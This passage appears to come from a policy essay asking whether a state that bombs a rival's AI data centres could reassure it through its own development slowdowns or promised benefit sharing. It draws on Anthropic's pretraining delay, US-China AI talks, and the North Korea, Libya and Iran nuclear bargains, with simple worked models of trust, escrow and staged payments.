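The clearest recent examples of self-restraint come from AI companies. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he added that "progress will still seem fast". In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

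According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small, even though six weeks seems long in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because Anthropic's other research continues and much of AI progress comes from that research.

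Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If it kept the wait in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

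These model results are very uncertain, but they suggest that an attacker could switch off its largest training run in front of inspectors and lose very little time. A target that wants a believable halt should therefore ask for one that also covers experiments and the use of AI in research.

Anthropic's delay also doesn't show that a state would give up a lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he supports three bills to restrain China and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Slowing American companies while limiting China's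 chips may be sensible policy, but a Chinese official would probably see it as a safer way for the United States to stay ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

A company's decision doesn't bind its competitors or its government, and the company can reverse it. Foreign observers may not distinguish so clearly between American companies and the American government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials who think this way might give Washington some credit for Anthropic's delay, but they would also hold Washington responsible for every American company that kept going.

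### What governments have agreed to

The American government has mostly encouraged its companies to keep developing AI. In September 2026 it signed an accord with six of them on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

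Talks with China have moved faster than many people expected. The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first dialogue in September, during trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The same article says the next round is due in November.

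Trump and Xi still sounded quite different on AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, the two countries had launched the new dialogue. Six days later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

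States made these commitments, so they are more relevant to a strike than anything Anthropic does. But an exchange of views and a warning channel don't limit what either country may train. They would help mainly by giving officials who already knew each other a way to negotiate such limits in a crisis.

Britain hopes to go further with a "Manchester Compact", which it plans to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could eventually help a target see whether an attacker had stopped its own AI development. But the compact is still a proposal, and none of its four subjects is a limit on the pace of development.

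If the United States struck a Chinese cluster in 2027, its officials could therefore point to few, if any, limits Washington had already accepted on American AI. They would have to offer the first serious limits after the bombing, when Chinese officials would have the least reason to believe the offer.

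## Could promised shares of AI's benefits reassure the target?

An attacker that won't slow its own AI development could still offer the target a share of the results. A target that expected new medicines, useful software and part of the profits would lose less by falling behind. But it would have to believe that the benefits would continue after it gave up its own programme.

### What an attacker could share and take back

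*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things a leading state could share: resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money. The table adds scientific results and a vote in a joint project, and lists the benefits roughly from easiest to hardest to withdraw.

| Benefit | How the attacker could withdraw it | Would it help the target rebuild its AI programme? |
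|---|---|---|
| Models on the attacker's servers | Block the accounts within minutes | A little, since the target could train its own models on the answers |
| Computing power on the attacker's servers | Block the accounts within minutes | Yes, unless the attacker restricts its use |
| A vote in a joint project | Ignore the vote or leave the project | Yes, if the target's scientists learn the methods |
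| A share of AI revenue | Stop paying, though the target keeps past payments | Yes, if anyone will sell it chips |
| Medical and scientific results | Withhold new ones | Hardly |
| Chips on the target's soil | Seize, sabotage or bomb them | Yes |
| Model weights | Impossible once the target has copied them | Yes |

Suppose the United States destroys China's largest clusters and then offers Chinese hospitals and companies the use of American models. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country can come to depend on foreign AI for its public services, and that the provider can then threaten to cut off access unless the country changes its policies. They also describe a state that restricts trade in a technology and then offers to relax the restrictions in return for a deal that preserves its lead. The American offer would be similar, but it would follow strikes instead of trade restrictions. Chinese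 officials who already feared a bid for dominance would see the United States trying to make China rely on American models after destroying its computers. They would also remember that none of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude was available in China in January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Chips and weights are more reassuring because the attacker can't switch them off from a distance. But if the attacker replaced all the chips it had destroyed, it would delay the target only until the replacements arrived. It might instead supply an older model, or chips with connections too slow for large training runs. Hospitals and businesses could use these, but they wouldn't fully restore the target's AI programme.

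Medical results look like a good compromise, since a drug formula keeps working whatever the attacker does later and is little help in training AI. But the attacker's companies would probably sell most new drugs abroad anyway. Dennis and colleagues similarly suggest that benefit sharing in general may be redundant if markets spread AI's benefits without it. A government would be unlikely to give up a national AI programme for medicines it could have bought, so the attacker would have to add something, such as free licences to manufacture them.

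### Proposals without an attack in mind

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits are meant to help poorer countries or to encourage states to join safety agreements. Under the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world economic output. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites the clause as an example of deliberate sharing, rather than the gradual spread of benefits through markets. OpenAI began with a similar idea, a cap on investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

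The clause would be weak reassurance after a strike. It binds companies, and a government that had just bombed a rival could use sanctions to stop them from paying. One useful feature is that the payment, as a share of profits, would grow with the attacker's wealth.

Joint projects would give the target some control as well as some income. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that would otherwise go without. More speculatively, the collaborative might also make competition between states less dangerous. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would make one international body the only developer of advanced AI and have it share the benefits among its members. Its staff would come from many countries, but they would have to pass security checks, and their access to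 sensitive research would be limited. The target's scientists might therefore work on the project without being allowed to see the research their government most feared.

Some of these schemes include mild pressure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews one in which states that want certification must restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states. None of these schemes covers how to offer a share of AI's benefits to a country whose data centres have just been struck.

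Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be harder than sharing with friendly countries, and note that benefit sharing may be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. They also cite research by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can make a race worse, because it gives a country that had been too far behind to compete a chance of winning.

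### Amodei's offer to rivals

Amodei's 2024 essay, the source of the phrase "eternal 1991", already paired shared benefits with force. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes a passage in which a coalition of democracies with military superiority would also offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. The coalition's remaining adversaries would eventually find it best to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

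An attacker's offer after a strike would closely resemble Amodei's, though he didn't propose bombing anyone. The rival would have to stop competing, with no date set for when it could resume, so the offer fits badly with a claim to want only a few years' delay. Corr, who supports the plan, would also have the coalition use AI to defeat Chinese censorship so that Chinese citizens could bring about democratic reforms. The Communist Party would regard that as a plan to remove it from power, and the medicines offered alongside it would do little to reassure the Party. The physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the strategy would harm American security too, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

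Later versions have been no more generous to China. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes a coalition whose members share chips, AI's economic benefits and mutual defence, and deny chips to adversaries. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would make membership as attractive as possible and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A target that had just lost two years to a strike would find this comparison alarming.

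In his September essay on slowing AI down, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility. Anthropic calls the prospect of Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. A government that agreed with Anthropic would be very reluctant to give China chips or model weights, which are the benefits China would have most reason to trust.

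### When a target should accept

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust an offer needs. A target values its AI programme at 100 and sees a 50% chance of losing it to attack, so carrying on is worth 50. The attacker offers benefits worth 60 if the target gives the programme up. If the attacker then breaks its promise, the target has nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker keeps its word. The target should accept only if

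60*q* ≥ 50,

which means *q* must be at least 83%.

Suppose the target puts *q* at 85%. The offer is then worth 51, and the target narrowly accepts. Now suppose the attacker strikes first and makes the same offer afterwards. The target expects more strikes if it rebuilds, so it raises its estimate of the chance of losing the programme to 70%. Carrying on is now worth 30, so the target needs only 50% confidence in the attacker's promise to accept. But the strike has also reduced its confidence from 85% to 40%, so the offer is worth only 24 and the target refuses.

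The strike prevented a settlement even though it made one more valuable. The attacker could raise its offer to 75, which would be worth the required 30 to a target that is 40% confident of receiving it. But the attacker would be more tempted to break a larger promise, so the target's confidence might fall further.

A believable threat could work better than a strike. If the threat also raised the target's expected chance of losing to 70%, but reduced its confidence that the attacker would keep its word only to 60%, the original offer would be worth 36 and the target would accept. This depends on the target trusting an attacker more if it hasn't yet used force, which seems reasonable but is hard to measure.

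### North Korea, 1994

Governments have offered similar bargains to states with nuclear programmes. In June 1994 the United States was seeking UN sanctions on North Korea and had considered bombing its reactor complex at Yongbyon. That October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium, and would let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States would arrange for two modern power reactors to be built by a target date of 2003 and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. It also promised formal assurances against nuclear attack and progress towards normal relations.

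North Korea kept the plutonium facilities frozen for eight years. The oil often came late, Washington didn't ease many sanctions until 2000, and builders didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody finished the power reactors.

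North Korea's leaders blamed Washington for the collapse. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they said publicly that only a strong deterrent could protect a country from attack. They may have half believed this all along, since the enrichment work suggests they were keeping another option open while the agreement was still in force.

### Libya, 2003

Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya had been under sanctions for years, American forces had just overthrown Saddam Hussein, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In return, Libya expected an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West, though no public treaty set out these terms.

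Libya largely got the rewards it was promised. The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, long after Libya had let the Americans fly out its centrifuge parts and weapon designs. Gaddafi still thought the rewards too small, and in 2009 Libya held up a shipment of highly enriched uranium to Russia for about a month in protest.

In March 2011 Western aircraft began bombing Gaddafi's forces, under a UN mandate to protect civilians as he suppressed an uprising. Rebels killed him that October. The Western governments hadn't publicly promised to protect him from a revolt, so they could say they had broken no promise. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam nevertheless concluded during the war that a country had to stay strong and could not trust the West. North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it,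 and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also called Gaddafi's disarmament a mistake.

### Iran, 2015

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, keep no more than 300 kg of it, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept extensive inspections. The United States, five other powers and the European Union promised to lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

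Both sides carried out the first steps. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, and the sanctions ended in January 2016. Iran's oil exports recovered strongly, although many foreign banks stayed away because they feared the remaining American sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement anyway, and by November he had restored the American sanctions. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

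Khamenei had allowed the negotiations but doubted they would succeed, and he said the experience had proved that the United States could not be trusted. In February 2025 he cited it to argue that new talks would be neither wise nor honourable. Iran still negotiated that spring, and the first air strikes came two days before the next scheduled round of talks.

### How easily each side could undo the bargain

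The three governments differed in how much they could recover when a bargain failed. North Korea had kept its reactor and used fuel, and restarted the reactor within months. Iran had kept its expertise and many of its centrifuges, and took about three years to reach 60% enrichment after the American withdrawal. Libya had shipped its equipment abroad and had little left to restart. North Korea is also the only one of the three that nobody has since bombed. (Its artillery within range of Seoul protected it long before it had nuclear weapons, so the bomb may not be the main reason.)

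A government deciding whether to give up its AI clusters would probably want to keep a way to restart them. North Korea's example would lead the attacker to the opposite conclusion, that the clusters should be dismantled. Their disagreement would probably be worse than in the nuclear cases. Iran could use oil revenue without nuclear weapons, but the AI benefits on offer would come from the same technology the target had given up. The attacker would also get better at making that technology every year.

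All three bargains also followed sanctions or threats. An attacker that had already destroyed the target's clusters would have to overcome more distrust than the Americans faced in 1994 or 2015.

### Escrow and third-party custody

A neutral party could hold the benefits until the target had kept its side of the bargain. Algeria did this in January 1981, when Iran released 52 American hostages, so the United States and Iran had to trust each other for no more than a few hours. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran, the Bank of England released the money, most of it to pay Iran's debts.

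A pause in AI training is harder to trade this way because there is no single moment when it is complete. The custodian would have to pay in instalments as inspectors confirmed that the target's clusters were still idle. The target would also need a custodian that the attacker couldn't influence. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to Qatar to be spent on food and medicine. A few weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said Qatar had agreed not to release the money. Most countries rich and stable enough to hold such sums have reasons to stay on good terms with the United States.

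The chips that Patell and Guest propose placing in a foreign country, as a penalty for broken promises, could also deliver benefits. The host could use them to run AI services for the target's hospitals and companies, and the attacker couldn't cut those services off without the host's help. They point out that an aggressor would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of trouble. To keep AI from making a deposit trivial, they suggest increasing the amount as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. It is hard to imagine a government giving up such an important technology for a share of another country's artefacts, but a deposit that grew with the attacker's economy might be worth negotiating over.

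### Exchange in stages

Small steps would reduce what the target loses if the attacker cheats. In the earlier example, the target refused an offer of 60 after a strike because it was only 40% confident in the attacker's promise. Suppose it may now seal its surviving clusters instead of dismantling them, and that restarting them after a betrayal would be worth 20. It should accept if

60*q* + 20(1 − *q*) ≥ 30,

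or whenever *q* is at least 25%. The attacker could get the same result by paying 20 of the 60 in advance, in a form it couldn't take back. A target with 40% confidence would accept either arrangement, although it trusts the attacker no more than before.

The interim nuclear deal that preceded the 2015 agreement worked this way. Over six months in 2014, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in eight instalments, some of which depended on progress in diluting its more highly enriched uranium. Both sides kept to the schedule. The Agreed Framework had stages too, but they stretched over many years. North Korea was to receive the key nuclear parts for its new reactors only after inspectors had checked its past plutonium production, and the agreement collapsed before either happened.

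Staged payments would therefore suit a two-year AI delay much better than an open-ended one. With eight quarterly payments of 7.5, the target would lose about three months' work and one payment if the attacker cheated after the first quarter. The attacker would run a similar risk, because the target could take a payment and then restart its clusters. Staged payments would not make Amodei's 2024 offer safe for a rival to accept, because a state that gives up competing for good has to keep trusting the payer after the last sealed cluster is obsolete and it has nothing left to restart.
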